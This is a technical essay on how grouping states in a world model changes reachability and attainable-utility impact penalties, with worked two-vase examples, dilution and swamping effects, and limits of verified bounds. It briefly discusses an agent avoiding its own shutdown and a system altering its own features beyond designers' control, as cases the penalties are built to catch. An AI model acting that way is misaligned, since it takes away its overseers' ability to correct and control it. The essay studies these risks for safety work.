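# How state abstraction in a world model changes what a reachability penalty counts as lost

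## Reachability penalties, abstract states and verified bounds

A reachability penalty reduces an AI agent's reward when its actions close off future possibilities. It is one answer to the side effects problem, which is how to build an agent that completes its task without damaging things that aren't part of the task. For example, a robot told to carry a box across a room should not smash a vase on the way. Nobody can list in advance everything that should stay unchanged, so researchers have looked for a general measure of disruption.

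The agent computes this measure in a world model, which is a formal description of the possible situations, the available actions, and where each action leads. No world model represents every real situation separately, so a person or a learning algorithm has to choose which situations to group into a single state. This grouping is called a state abstraction, and it affects what the penalty can count as a loss. If an agent moves the world between two situations that the model represents as the same state, the calculation treats the world as unchanged. The same problem arises in proving a limit on the damage an agent can do, since the proof is also about states of a model.

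### Markov decision processes and reachability

The usual formal setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function p(z|x,a) that gives the probability of landing in state z after action a in state x, a reward function r, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. At each step the agent observes the state, takes an action and collects a reward. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. "Markov" means that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state and action. Work on side effects adds a no-op action, under which the world carries on as if the agent were switched off for that step.

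Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, split an impact penalty into two choices. One is a baseline state, with which to compare the state the agent has actually brought about. The other is a measure d of how far the actual state deviates from that baseline. The agent then receives, at every step,

r(state, action) − β · d(current; baseline),

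where β sets the strength of the penalty. Their reason for a penalty rather than a prohibition is that some tasks require irreversible acts. An agent cannot make an omelette without breaking eggs, and a large enough reward for the omelette will outweigh the charge for the eggs, whereas the second or two saved by walking through a vase will not outweigh the charge for the vase.

Their deviation measures rest on reachability. Write R(x;y) for the reachability of state y from state x:

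R(x;y) = max over policies π of E[γ_r^N],

where N is the number of steps that π takes to get from x to y, and γ_r is a separate discount factor, at most 1. A state always reaches itself, so R(y;y) = 1. For any other starting point the value follows step by step, from the best available action:

R(x;y) = γ_r · max over a of Σ_z p(z|x,a) R(z;y).

With γ_r = 0.99, a state that the agent can surely reach in ten steps has reachability of about 0.90, and a state it can never reach has reachability 0. With γ_r = 1, which removes the discount, R(x;y) is the highest probability, under any policy, of ever reaching y, however long it takes. Krakovna and colleagues prove that discounted reachability approaches this probability as γ_r approaches 1. Undiscounted reachability drops only when reaching a state becomes impossible or less likely, while discounted reachability also drops when reaching it takes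 longer, for example because the agent would have to push a box back.

### What to compare with

Using the agent's starting state as the baseline causes problems when other things also change the world. When a diner at a sushi conveyor belt eats a dish, that dish is gone for good, so an agent penalized for every possibility lost since the start has a reason to take the dish away from the diner. The inaction baseline, the state the world would be in had the agent never acted, removes that incentive but can create another. Suppose the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt that would have carried it to destruction. The intact vase is now a deviation from the baseline, so the agent may collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, therefore introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which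 imagines the agent skipping only its latest action, so that each action is penalized once. By itself this baseline misses delayed damage, so its users also simulate doing nothing for a while, both after the action and after skipping it, and compare the outcomes. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, showed that this fix can leave an agent with no reason to prevent delayed damage. An agent that opens the front door is penalized immediately for the vase the wind would knock over if the door stayed open, and closing the door does not reduce the penalty. They recommend returning to the inaction baseline measured from the start. According to *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), some form of inaction is still the usual baseline in this literature. For abstraction, the most important point is that each of these baselines is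 itself a state of the model, so any merging of states applies to the baseline as well.

### Three ways to score lost options

The simplest deviation measure is 1 − R(current; baseline), which is how hard it is to return to the baseline. Once the agent has done anything irreversible, the measure stays at its maximum of 1, so breaking a hundred vases incurs the same penalty as breaking one. An agent that must break something then has no incentive to avoid breaking more.

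Relative reachability fixes this by looking at all the states the agent might want to get to, rather than at the baseline state alone:

d(current; baseline) = (1/|S|) Σ_s max(R(baseline;s) − R(current;s), 0).

The penalty is the average, over all |S| target states, of the drop in reachability compared with the baseline, with gains counted as zero. It is 0 when the agent can still reach every state at least as well as it could from the baseline. It is always below 1, because the current state can reach itself and so contributes no loss. The basic definition gives every state in the model the same weight. Krakovna and colleagues mention unequal weights as a possible extension, because people care much more about some states than others.

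Turner and colleagues start from a different idea of what an option is. They give the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions R_1, R_2 and so on, none of which needs to be the "right" one. For each of them the attainable utility is the best total discounted reward the agent could still collect if it pursued that function. The penalty for action a in state s is the total change compared with the no-op ∅:

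penalty(s,a) = Σ_i |Q_i(s,a) − Q_i(s,∅)|,

where Q_i(s,a) is the attainable utility for R_i after taking a in s. They then divide by the sum of the no-op values, so that the size of the penalty does not depend on the units of the auxiliary rewards. The intuition is that a broken vase gets in the way of every objective that involves vases, and spilt paint gets in the way of every objective that involves a clean floor. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue many arbitrary goals will probably preserve its ability to pursue the one its designers meant, and in small gridworlds even randomly drawn auxiliary functions did the job.

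The absolute value in the formula penalizes the agent even for becoming better at the correct task. Turner and colleagues keep it so that the penalty covers avoiding shutdown. If doing nothing would lead to the agent being switched off, then avoiding shutdown raises nearly every attainable utility, and a measure that counted only decreases would not penalize it. Krakovna and colleagues point out that the penalty also discourages useful changes that open up new possibilities.

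Attainable utility becomes relative reachability if it uses one auxiliary reward function per state, worth 1 on arrival at that state and 0 otherwise, and counts only decreases. Of the two measures, attainable utility is the one people are still extending. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces its Q-values with arbitrary scoring functions and its fixed penalty weight with one that adjusts during operation, to guarantee a limit on the rate of violations.

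The future-task measure, from the 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues, gives nearly the same result. It starts from the idea that side effects matter because someone may later want another task done in the same environment. A goal state g is drawn uniformly at random from all states. Two hypothetical agents head for g, one from the current state and one from the baseline state, and the reward comes only when both have arrived. If they need n and n′ steps, the value is the expectation of γ^max(n,n′). A goal that is unreachable from the baseline state therefore contributes nothing, whatever the real agent does, so the agent has no incentive to interfere with the sushi.

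In a deterministic world, where each action has one certain outcome, γ^max(n,n′) is just the smaller of the two reachabilities (here with γ as the reachability discount). The measure is then

F(current; baseline) = (1/|S|) Σ_g min(R(current;g), R(baseline;g)).

For any two numbers, min(a,b) = b − max(b − a, 0). Put R(current;g) for a and R(baseline;g) for b, average over g, and out comes

F = (average of R(baseline;g) over g) − d(current; baseline),

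with d the relative reachability from above. When the baseline is the starting state or inaction from the start, the agent has no influence on the first term, and rewarding F amounts to penalizing d. Chance breaks the equality. Suppose the agent is exactly where the baseline is, and from there a single attempt at some goal succeeds half the time and otherwise fails for good. Relative reachability is zero, and the smaller of the two reachabilities is 1/2, but the two hypothetical agents make separate attempts and both succeed only a quarter of the time.

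### Two vases, four states

Krakovna and colleagues' 2018 paper includes a worked example small enough to check by hand. A room contains two vases. The agent has one action that breaks vase 1 and another that breaks vase 2, nothing mends a vase, and the agent's task is to do nothing. That gives four fine states, "fine" meaning states of the more detailed model, before any merging. Without discount, reachability is 1 or 0:

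| From ↓ to → | Both intact | Only vase 1 broken | Only vase 2 broken | Both broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both intact | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only vase 1 broken | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Only vase 2 broken | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both broken | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

From the baseline, "both intact", the agent can reach all four states. After it breaks vase 1, it can no longer reach "both intact" or "only vase 2 broken", so it has lost two of the four states and the score is 2/4. After it breaks both vases, it can reach only "both broken", so it has lost three states and the score is 3/4, the highest that any pair of states in a four-state model can produce. The simpler measure, 1 − R(current; baseline), gives 1 in both cases.

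The future-task measure gives the same penalties, as it should in a deterministic world. The baseline's average reachability is 1. The average of the smaller reachabilities is 2/4 with one vase broken and 1/4 with two, and subtracting these from 1 gives penalties of 2/4 and 3/4. With a discount, the penalty is (1 + γ_r)/4 for breaking one vase and (1 + 2γ_r)/4 for breaking both, or about 0.498 and 0.745 at γ_r = 0.99.

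A third comparison matters for abstraction. Suppose vase 2 would have broken anyway, but the agent's actions led to vase 1 breaking instead. The baseline is "only vase 2 broken" and the current state is "only vase 1 broken". Both can still lead to "both broken", and neither can lead back to "both intact". The agent can no longer reach the baseline state, but it has gained access to the current one. Relative reachability counts only the loss and gives a score of 1/4. Counting absolute changes, as the attainable-utility penalty does, would give 2/4. Whether 1/4 is a sensible penalty for swapping one broken vase for another depends on whether anyone cares which vase survives, and the formula can reflect that only through the list of states.

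### Why models merge states

A state abstraction is a map φ that assigns every fine state to exactly one abstract state. The fine states assigned to the same abstract state form a block. In the vase room, one natural φ keeps "both intact" and "both broken" separate and merges the other two states into one abstract state, "one vase broken". That block has two members, which alone is enough to make the score for breaking vase 1 differ from 2/4.

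The main reason to merge states is to reduce their number. A room where only vases can change has four states with two vases and 1,048,576 with twenty. For the twenty-vase room, exact relative reachability needs the reachability between every pair of states, about 1.1 trillion numbers. Krakovna and colleagues say the exact measure is not tractable beyond gridworlds (toy environments made of a few dozen squares), and suggest averaging over a set of representative states instead. They also define a version for large state spaces that gives the agent partial credit, e^(−δ), for getting within distance δ of a target. Someone still has to decide which states are representative or how far apart two states are, which is much the same as deciding which states to merge.

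Even the four-state model is an abstraction. Its state "only vase 1 broken" covers every arrangement of the shards, every position of the furniture and every hour of the day. A model is therefore fine only in comparison with some other model. Physics presumably has a most detailed level of description, but nobody computes penalties at that level.

The natural state of an agent built on a language model is its whole transcript, which includes every prompt, tool call and reply so far and grows without limit. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) replaces the transcript with the answers to a short list of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent is inside a protected directory or whether an irreversible call has executed. Ten questions give at most 1,024 abstract states, which a computer can analyse completely.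 The method assumes that these abstract states are Markov, meaning that the answers and the next type of action together fix the probabilities of what happens next. This is a strong assumption, because an agent that has deleted a temporary file and one that has deleted the only backup could easily have the same ten answers.

In other work, the agent learns the abstraction. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that refine a predictive model while building a symbolic abstraction of it, and use the abstraction for formal reasoning. The paper bases its case for feasibility partly on recent methods that learn a world model along with a measure of its abstraction error.

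### Proving that the score stays low

A penalty only discourages side effects, and an agent will still cause them if the task reward is large enough. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of approaches that aim for a guarantee, using three components. A world model describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain. A safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or at least a sound bound on the probability that it fails to. The model need not be complete, and how much detail it needs depends on the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues note in a footnote that a more abstract set of states can make a specification easier to express and verify, but can also make the predictions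 less accurate. They still ask that the model cover every potential effect relevant to the specification, and err on the side of including too many possible effects rather than too few.

The proposal has changed since 2024. It is now pursued mainly through a £59 million programme at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which Dalrymple directed and Nora Ammann now leads. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency dropped a planned second phase on cyber-physical systems because frontier AI had advanced faster than expected, and put £22 million into eight projects on proving software and hardware secure. In an interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, Dalrymple described the aim as keeping an untrusted AI in a container and releasing only the artefacts it has proved correct, without trying to prove the AI itself safe. The verifier part is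 advancing quickly. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports machine-checked security proofs for 123 open-source libraries. But compiled code is easier to verify than a physical setting such as a room with vases in it, which lacks the fairly exact description that already exists for machine instructions.

Impact scores fit this framework fairly well. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's programme thesis of May 2026, includes an example specification that caps the probability of some harm relative to what would have happened had the system done nothing, which is similar to the inaction baseline. To verify a bound on relative reachability, one would fix a world model, a policy, a baseline and a number c, then prove that d(current; baseline) ≤ c in every state the policy can lead to, according to the model. If the model involves chance,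 the claim might be that the score exceeds c with probability at most some small number. In the vase room, with "both intact" as the baseline, a policy that never uses the action for vase 2 has a provable bound of 2/4, and one that uses neither action has a bound of 0. A bound of 3/4 holds for every policy, so proving it gives no information about a particular one.

All of these proofs are correct statements about the model. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) argues, in the context of software agents, that a formal specification of the real world is itself a model, so a proof can narrow the gap between the two but cannot certify that it has closed. For impact scores, the gap depends on the abstraction, which determines the states that d averages over, the reachabilities between them and the baseline. Suppose a verifier returns a bound of 1/10 for a household robot. The robot may really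 leave nearly every option open, or the abstraction may put a ruined kitchen and an untidy one in the same block. The bound alone cannot distinguish these cases, because it is 1/10 in both.

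## How merging and splitting states changes the count of lost options

Relative reachability is an average over target states, so changing which states are included can change the score, even if the model gets every transition right and the agent does the same thing. The two-vase room shows how large the difference can be.

### Three mergings of the same room

This example keeps the four fine states, undiscounted reachability and the baseline "both intact", and merges the states in three ways. One abstraction records only the number of broken vases, which leaves three abstract states. Another records only the condition of vase 1, which leaves two. The last puts all four fine states into one block. Each abstract model correctly represents which blocks the agent can reach from each block. For example, in either state with one broken vase, the agent can break the other vase but cannot mend the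 broken one.

| States in the model | Break vase 1 | Break vase 2 | Break both | Vase 1 breaks instead of vase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four fine states | 2/4 | 2/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Number of broken vases | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Vase 1 only | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| One block | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the model records only how many vases are broken, an agent that breaks vase 1 loses one of three targets, "none broken". The fine model also counts "only vase 2 broken" as lost, but the coarser model merges that state with the agent's current state, "only vase 1 broken". The last column falls from 1/4 to 0 for the same reason. This may be acceptable to someone who owns two identical vases.

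When the model records only vase 1, breaking vase 2 adds no penalty. The score in the last column rises to 1/2, twice its value in the fine model, so merging can raise a score as well as lower it. If all states are merged into one block, the penalty is zero whatever the agent does.

The choice of list can also change what the agent does. Krakovna and colleagues tested relative reachability in a gridworld where a box blocks the agent's way. The short route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays stuck. The longer route pushes it to the side, and the agent can push it back but ends up on the other side of the box. Neither route lets the agent restore the exact starting arrangement. With every box position on the list, the corner route gets a larger penalty, and the agent took the longer route for penalty strengths β between 0.05 and 2. If the list had only two blocks, "exactly as at the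 start" and "anything else", both routes would get a penalty of 1/2, and the agent would have no reason to take the longer one. The simpler measure 1 − R(current; baseline), which is relative reachability with the baseline state as its only target, fails in this environment for the same reason.

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes an AI system that runs a chemical plant and earns reward for its production rate, minus a penalty for the mass of waste it releases. Some reactions produce toxic waste and others produce harmless waste such as oxygen, but the penalty counts only mass. The system may therefore choose a reaction with a little toxic waste over one with more harmless waste. Adjusting the strength of the penalty doesn't help, because a strong penalty makes the system shut down the plant, and under a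 weaker one it still prefers the toxic reaction. This penalty measures distance instead of reachability, but like the model that leaves out vase 2, it misses a difference that matters.

### Dilution and swamping

Splitting states causes different problems. The state "both broken" covers every way the shards can lie. Suppose a more detailed model splits it into 97 arrangements, and the agent can produce any of them when it breaks the second vase. That model has 100 states.

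If the agent can also rearrange the shards afterwards, it can reach any of the 97 arrangements from any other. Breaking both vases then loses only the three states that contain an intact vase, so the score for breaking both drops from 3/4 to 3/100. The score for breaking one vase drops from 2/4 to 2/100. This is dilution, in which extra targets that the agent can still reach make every other loss a smaller share of the total.

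If each arrangement is permanent, an agent that breaks both vases ends up in one arrangement and loses the other 96, along with the three states that contain an intact vase, so it scores 99/100. Breaking one vase still scores 2/100, because all 97 arrangements remain reachable. With n arrangements, breaking both vases scores 3/(n + 3) if the agent can rearrange the shards and (n + 2)/(n + 3) if it can't. Both formulas give 3/4 when n = 1, but as n grows the first approaches 0 and the second approaches 1, even though the damage is two broken vases in every case. Of the 99 states lost in the permanent case, 96 are other arrangements of the shards. Losses that nobody cares about therefore make up nearly all of the score, an effect called swamping.

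Dilution is the milder problem for an agent that trades reward against a penalty. Both scores in the example shrank by a factor of 25, so multiplying β by 25 restores the old behaviour. An early version of the paper by Krakovna and colleagues avoided dilution by adding up the losses without dividing by the number of states. Breaking both vases then scores 3 with or without the 96 extra arrangements, provided the agent can rearrange the shards. If it can't, the extra arrangements raise the score to 99. Dilution is more serious for a verified bound, because the bound is an absolute number. A proof that d ≤ 1/10 rules out breaking either vase in the four-state room, but permits breaking both in the room with 97 movable arrangements.

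No choice of β fixes swamping in general. For example, the four-state room could have a patch of wet cement by the door that is either smooth or permanently marked with one of 96 possible footprints. The room would then have 4 × 97 = 388 states.

- Stepping in the cement leaves 4 states within reach, so the score is 384/388, or about 0.990.
- Breaking both vases without touching the cement leaves 97 states within reach, so the score is 291/388, or 0.75.
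- Doing both leaves one state, and the score is 387/388, or about 0.997.

So leaving a footprint gets a larger penalty than breaking everything in the room, and once the agent has left one, breaking both vases adds only 3/388. Relative reachability was meant to give an agent that must do one irreversible thing a reason to avoid others, but with this list of states the agent has almost no such reason. Suppose that the task requires crossing the cement and that the penalty applies once. The penalty strength β must be low enough that crossing is still worthwhile, and high enough that 3/388 of it outweighs whatever the agent would gain by breaking the vases. Both are possible only if the task is worth more than 128 times that gain. Lindner and colleagues say that people usually choose the strength by starting high and reducing it until the agent behaves as desired. They point out that reducing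 it in fixed steps can take the agent straight from doing nothing to being unsafe.

Extra detail doesn't always distort the score. Adding a light switch to the vase room, without the cement, doubles the number of states to eight and doubles every loss. All the scores stay the same because the agent can flip the switch at any time. The shards distorted the score because the model added detail to only one outcome, and the footprint did so because the agent couldn't undo it.

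No agent can undo most changes in physical detail. Every movement displaces air, for example, and nobody can put the molecules back where they were. In a model at that level of detail, almost none of the states reachable after doing nothing would still be reachable after an action, so raising an arm would be penalized about as much as smashing both vases. Lindner and colleagues describe the resulting dilemma for impact penalties in chaotic environments, where a strong penalty stops the agent from acting at all and a weak one allows real side effects.

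Lindner and colleagues also discuss a remedy from Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein, who advised against describing states with very fine features. For example, an agent that forecasts online sales should work with broad aggregates and not model each customer separately. Lindner and colleagues see two remaining problems. Small disturbances can grow until they affect the coarse features too, as happens in the weather. And an advanced system might predict better by changing its own features, in which case the designers would no longer control how fine those features are.

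### Reaching any member of a block

The reachability R(x;B) of a block B has the same formula as for a single state, except that N now counts the steps until the policy first reaches any state in B. In a deterministic world, this equals the reachability of the member that is easiest to reach. In a stochastic world, it can be higher. Suppose the agent can break a vase only by throwing its one ball, which hits vase 1 half the time and vase 2 the other half. Then "only vase 1 broken" and "only vase 2 broken" each have reachability 1/2, while the block containing both has reachability 1.

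Block targets remove the shard problem. If the 97 arrangements form one block, the agent can reach that block whichever arrangement it has produced, and the score for breaking both vases returns to 3/4.

The drawback of merging states is that an agent can lose access to all but one state in a block without penalty. Take a room with a hundred vases and a model with two abstract states, "at least one vase intact" and "no vase intact". The first block contains 2^100 − 1 fine states. An agent can smash 99 vases without leaving it, and both blocks remain reachable, so the score is 0. It jumps to 1/2 when the last vase breaks. Abstract models can also contain paths back that don't exist in the fine model, but that is a separate error. Here every path is correct, and the penalty misses the loss because no target represents it.

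### Similarity as graded merging

A merging makes an all-or-nothing judgement about each pair of states: either they count as the same or they don't. The partial credit that Krakovna and colleagues give for getting within distance δ of a target is a graded alternative. In the early version of their paper they called the resulting measure similarity-based coverage ("coverage" was their word at the time for reachability). The coverage of target s from state x is

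C(x;s) = max over policies π of Σ_t (1 − γ) γ^t E[exp(−δ(X_t, s))],

where the sum runs over t = 0, 1, 2 and so on, X_t is the state that π has brought about after t steps from x, and γ is the reachability discount. At each step the agent earns credit between 0 and 1 for how close it is to the target. The factors (1 − γ)γ^t add up to 1, so coverage also lies between 0 and 1. The undiscounted version uses the closeness that the agent can achieve in the long run, max over π of the limit of E[exp(−δ(X_t, s))] as t grows. In either case, coverage replaces R in the relative reachability formula.

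Exact reachability is the limiting case in which δ is 0 when the two states are identical and infinite otherwise, so the agent earns a credit of 1 at the target and 0 everywhere else. A policy that arrives after N steps and stays there collects (1 − γ)(γ^N + γ^(N+1) + …) = γ^N. The highest expected value of γ^N that any policy achieves is discounted reachability as defined earlier. In the undiscounted version, the same δ gives the probability of ever reaching the target.

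Ordinary merging is another special case, in which δ is 0 inside each block and infinite between blocks. Coverage then becomes the reachability of the target's block, again provided that the agent can stay there. If δ is 0 everywhere, coverage is always 1 and every score is 0, as when all states are merged into one block.

Finite distances between states give scores between those for fully separate states and those for merged states. In the four-state vase room, let each vase whose condition differs add a fixed amount to the distance, and let q be the credit for a state in which exactly one vase differs from the target. The undiscounted scores are then (1 − q)/2 for breaking one vase, (1 − q)(3 + q)/4 for breaking both, and (1 − q)/4 for breaking vase 1 instead of vase 2. At q = 0, these are the usual 2/4, 3/4 and 1/4. At q = 1/2, they are 1/4, 7/16 and 1/8. As q approaches 1, they all approach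 0, because a broken vase counts as nearly equivalent to an intact one.

These scores are only as sensible as the distance between states used to compute them. The same is true of the penalty in *All's Well That Ends Well*, which also uses such a distance and works with agents that have no model of their environment. The paper proves that the size of its penalty depends only on the agent's final impact, and analyses how the choice of penalty affects an agent's behaviour.

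Similarity-based coverage fixes swamping but not dilution. If the 97 shard arrangements are at distance 0 from one another, they all stay covered once the agent has produced one of them, so breaking both vases scores 3/100 whether or not the agent can rearrange the shards. The penalty is still diluted because the arrangements make up 97 of the 100 entries in the average.

### Weights on targets

Dilution is a matter of weight. *Low impact agency* (2023) writes relative reachability and attainable utility as instances of one formula,

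d(current; baseline) = Σ_x w_x f(V_x(baseline) − V_x(current)),

in which x runs over the things the measure keeps track of, V_x is how well the agent can achieve x, w_x is the weight of x, and f turns a difference into a charge. Relative reachability has one x per state, each with weight 1/|S|, and attainable utility has one per auxiliary reward function, each with weight 1 divided by the sum of the no-op values. Merging states in relative reachability changes the list of x and the weights at the same time. It is possible to change only one of them.

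For example, keep all 100 states of the shard model as separate targets, but give the 97 arrangements a total weight of 1/4, so that each counts for 1/388. Give the other three states 1/4 each. Dilution disappears. Swamping remains, but the shards can't add more than their total weight. Here are the scores for all four combinations:

| Targets and weights | Break one vase | Break both, shards movable | Break both, shards permanent |
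|---|---|---|---|
| 100 separate targets, equal weights | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.99 |
| 100 separate targets, shards share 1/4 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.997 |
| Shards at distance 0, equal weights | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Shards as one block, four equal weights | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Only the last row reproduces the four-state scores, but it isn't always the best treatment. If the members of a block are real alternatives, separate targets with a shared weight are better, because each lost alternative then adds its share to the penalty. In the room with a hundred vases, for example, breaking the first 99 would add to the penalty instead of leaving it unchanged.

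With equal weights, the penalty also counts the loss of states that nobody wants. The basic relative reachability formula contains no notion of desirability, although *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* describes it as preserving the ability to reach desirable states. Suppose the agent can lock both intact vases permanently in a display case, which adds a fifth state to the vase room, and that all five states are reachable from the start. After either locking the vases away or breaking both, the agent can reach only one state, so both actions score 4/5. Putting "both intact" and "locked away" in one block and giving the broken states zero weight would score locking the vases away 0 and breaking them 1. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning such weights from human feedback. A later section discusses who decides what matters.

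Discounting also gives distant states less weight, whether or not anyone intends it. With γ_r = 0.99, a target 100 steps from the baseline state has a reachability of about 0.37 from there, so losing it completely adds about a third as much to the penalty as losing the baseline state. *Low impact agency* similarly notes that, in the future-task measure, the penalty for losing access to a goal depends on how many steps the goal is from the baseline.

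### Rewards on blocks and rewards on fine states

In attainable utility, auxiliary reward functions replace the list of targets, so whether merging and splitting states matter depends on which states those functions reward differently. Turner and colleagues used random functions that gave each fine state an independent reward between 0 and 1, and five such functions were enough to prevent side effects.

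In the vase room, when the discount is close to 1 and nothing changes by itself, the attainable utility per step is roughly the highest reward among the states the agent can still reach. If each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the expected maximum over n states is n/(n + 1). The agent can reach four states from "both intact", so the expected value there is 4/5. With one vase broken it is 2/3, and with both broken it is 1/2. Without dividing by the no-op values, the expected penalty is therefore 2/15 (about 0.13) for breaking one vase and 3/10 for breaking both.

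Splitting "both broken" into the 97 arrangements, with a separate reward drawn for each, brings back both dilution and swamping. If the shards are movable, breaking both vases lowers the expected value from 100/101 to 97/98, a loss of about 0.0003. If the shards are permanent, the expected value drops to 1/2, a loss of about 0.49. Dividing by the no-op value, about 0.99, hardly changes these losses.

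If the rewards are constant on blocks, so that every arrangement of the shards earns the same, the penalties stay at 2/15 and 3/10 however many arrangements the model contains. Krakovna has made the same argument with vases of different colours. A reward for having a vase in the room gives the same penalty after someone refines the model to distinguish green vases from blue ones. A random reward function on the refined model may value green and blue differently, and the penalty then changes. She also noted that relative reachability is unaffected by the refinement if its targets may be sets of states, such as "any state with a green or a blue vase".

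The gridworld results don't contradict this. Those worlds contain little besides the agent and a crate, a vase or some other moving object, so their fine states already had almost no irrelevant detail. For richer environments, Turner and colleagues suggested using a small set of task-related rewards, learned by first training the agent to handle vases, to clean and to make widgets. Such rewards would hardly differ between one pile of shards and another.

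### The painted wall

Turner has nevertheless argued, in an online discussion, that attainable utility differs from relative reachability in kind. In his view, an event has a large impact on someone if it changes their ability to get what they want, and counting states can't capture that. He gave the example of a person in a room with two choices. Choice A, which is available only now, paints part of a wall yellow, and the paint can't be removed within any period that the discount makes relevant. Choice B, which is always available, ravages the surrounding environment. According to Turner, relative reachability ranks A as the greater impact, while attainable utility, with ordinary human values as the reward, ranks B as greater.

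A model with four states shows how relative reachability produces this ranking. The wall is plain or yellow, and the environment is intact or ravaged. If the person does nothing, the chance to paint passes, and they can reach two states, "plain and intact" and "plain and ravaged". After A, the wall is permanently yellow, so they can reach neither state, and the score is 2/4. After B, they are in "plain and ravaged" and have lost only "plain and intact", so the score is 1/4. Painting the wall gets twice the penalty because each target state is a complete description of the world, including the wall's colour.

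Turner's argument doesn't depend on human values alone. He also considered random rewards that add up the colours of the pixels the agent sees. Even if such a reward penalises yellow, the agent can look at another part of the room, so painting the wall yellow hardly changes the reward it can attain. But a reward on pixels also brings its own abstraction, because it ignores every difference that doesn't show up in the image.

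Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, agreed that attainable utility would penalize painting the wall much less, because utility functions tend to depend on particular aspects of the state. He added that relative reachability seems able to gain the same advantage by using features of the state. This is true in the four-state model. If the targets are "environment intact" and "environment ravaged", painting the wall scores 0 and ravaging the environment scores 1/2.

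The experiments in *Conservative Agency* can't show which of the two views is right. Relative reachability failed two of the five tests that attainable utility passed, but Turner and colleagues traced the failures to its baseline and to its counting only losses. They expected it to pass all five if it used their baseline and counted gains too, and none of the tests added irrelevant detail to the list of states. Shah's reply about the painted wall seems right, since relative reachability is attainable utility with one particular set of rewards, and a designer could use others.

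The penalty still depends on how the model divides the world into features. Suppose the model describes the wall with one feature and the environment with ten, each with two possible values, and treats each of the 22 values as a target. Painting the wall loses one target and scores 1/22, while ravaging the environment loses ten and scores 10/22. If the model instead describes the wall panel by panel, with ten features, and the environment with one, painting the wall scores 10/22 and ravaging the environment scores 1/22.

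## How merging hides irreversibility and how it invents it

In the examples so far, the coarse models were right about where the agent could go, and the score changed only because the list of targets changed. Merging can also make the transitions wrong. When an action works in some states of a block and fails in others, the model needs a rule for what the action does to the block as a whole, and each of the usual rules sometimes gives a wrong score.

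### A vase that comes apart

Suppose a vase made of interlocking pieces has three fine states: Intact, Taken Apart (all pieces kept) and Smashed (some pieces lost). The agent can take an intact vase apart, and it can smash the vase in either of the first two states. The "reassemble" action works only from Taken Apart, and nothing repairs a smashed vase.

Suppose the baseline is Intact and there is no discount. The agent can reach all three states from Intact. After taking the vase apart, it can still reach all three because it can put the pieces back together, so the score is 0. After smashing the vase, it can no longer reach Intact or Taken Apart, so the score is 2/3.

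A model that records only whether the vase is in one piece would merge Taken Apart and Smashed into one block, Broken. "Take apart" and "smash" then both lead from Intact to Broken, but the merge leaves open whether "reassemble" leads back.

An optimistic model includes a transition if at least one fine state in the block can make it. Taken Apart can return to Intact, so the model has a path from Broken to Intact even if the vase was smashed. Both actions then score 0. That is correct for taking the vase apart, but it hides the irreversibility of smashing it, after which the agent can no longer reach two of the three fine states.

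A pessimistic model includes a transition only if every fine state in the block can make it with the same action. Smashed can't return to Intact, so Broken, the block that contains Smashed, has no way out. Smashing the vase and taking it apart each lose one of the two abstract states, so both score 1/2. Taking the vase apart can be undone, so its irreversibility in this model is invented.

Smashing still scores below the fine model's 2/3, even though the pessimistic rule has removed every doubtful way back. The rule affects only the paths, but merging has also changed the list of targets. The fine model counts Taken Apart as a second lost state. In the merged model, Taken Apart belongs to the block the agent is already in, so it counts as reached. Weighting each block by its number of members lowers the score further, to 1/3, because Intact then has only 1/3 of the weight.

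Pessimistic transitions can also lower a score by reducing what the baseline can reach. Suppose someone has taken the vase apart to clean it, so the baseline is Taken Apart, and the agent throws the pieces out. This puts the vase in a fourth fine state, Gone, which the agent can bring about from any other state and can never leave. The agent has lost access to three of the four states, so the real loss is 3/4. The merged model has the abstract states Intact, Broken and Gone. With optimistic transitions, the baseline can reach all three, and the score is 2/3. With pessimistic transitions, the baseline has no path to Intact, so the agent has cut off only Broken, and the score is 1/3. Relative reachability subtracts one reachability from another, so a rule that lowers both can shrink the difference. An estimate that is never too low has to treat the two reachabilities differently, which is why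 methods for bounding the score use both kinds of transition.

### Averaging treats a fixed fact as a coin toss

A model learned from data usually estimates how often an action led from one block to another. Vereecken, Dickens and Russo (2026), in *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, give the general form of such a model. Each fine state x in a block B has a weight w_x, the weights within a block add up to 1, and the probability that action a leads from B to another block C is

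p(C|B,a) = Σ_{x in B} w_x Σ_{y in C} p(y|x,a).

The fine model doesn't determine the weights, so one abstraction allows many abstract models. If Taken Apart has weight w within Broken and Smashed has weight 1 − w, then "reassemble" leads from Broken to Intact with probability w and otherwise leaves the vase Broken.

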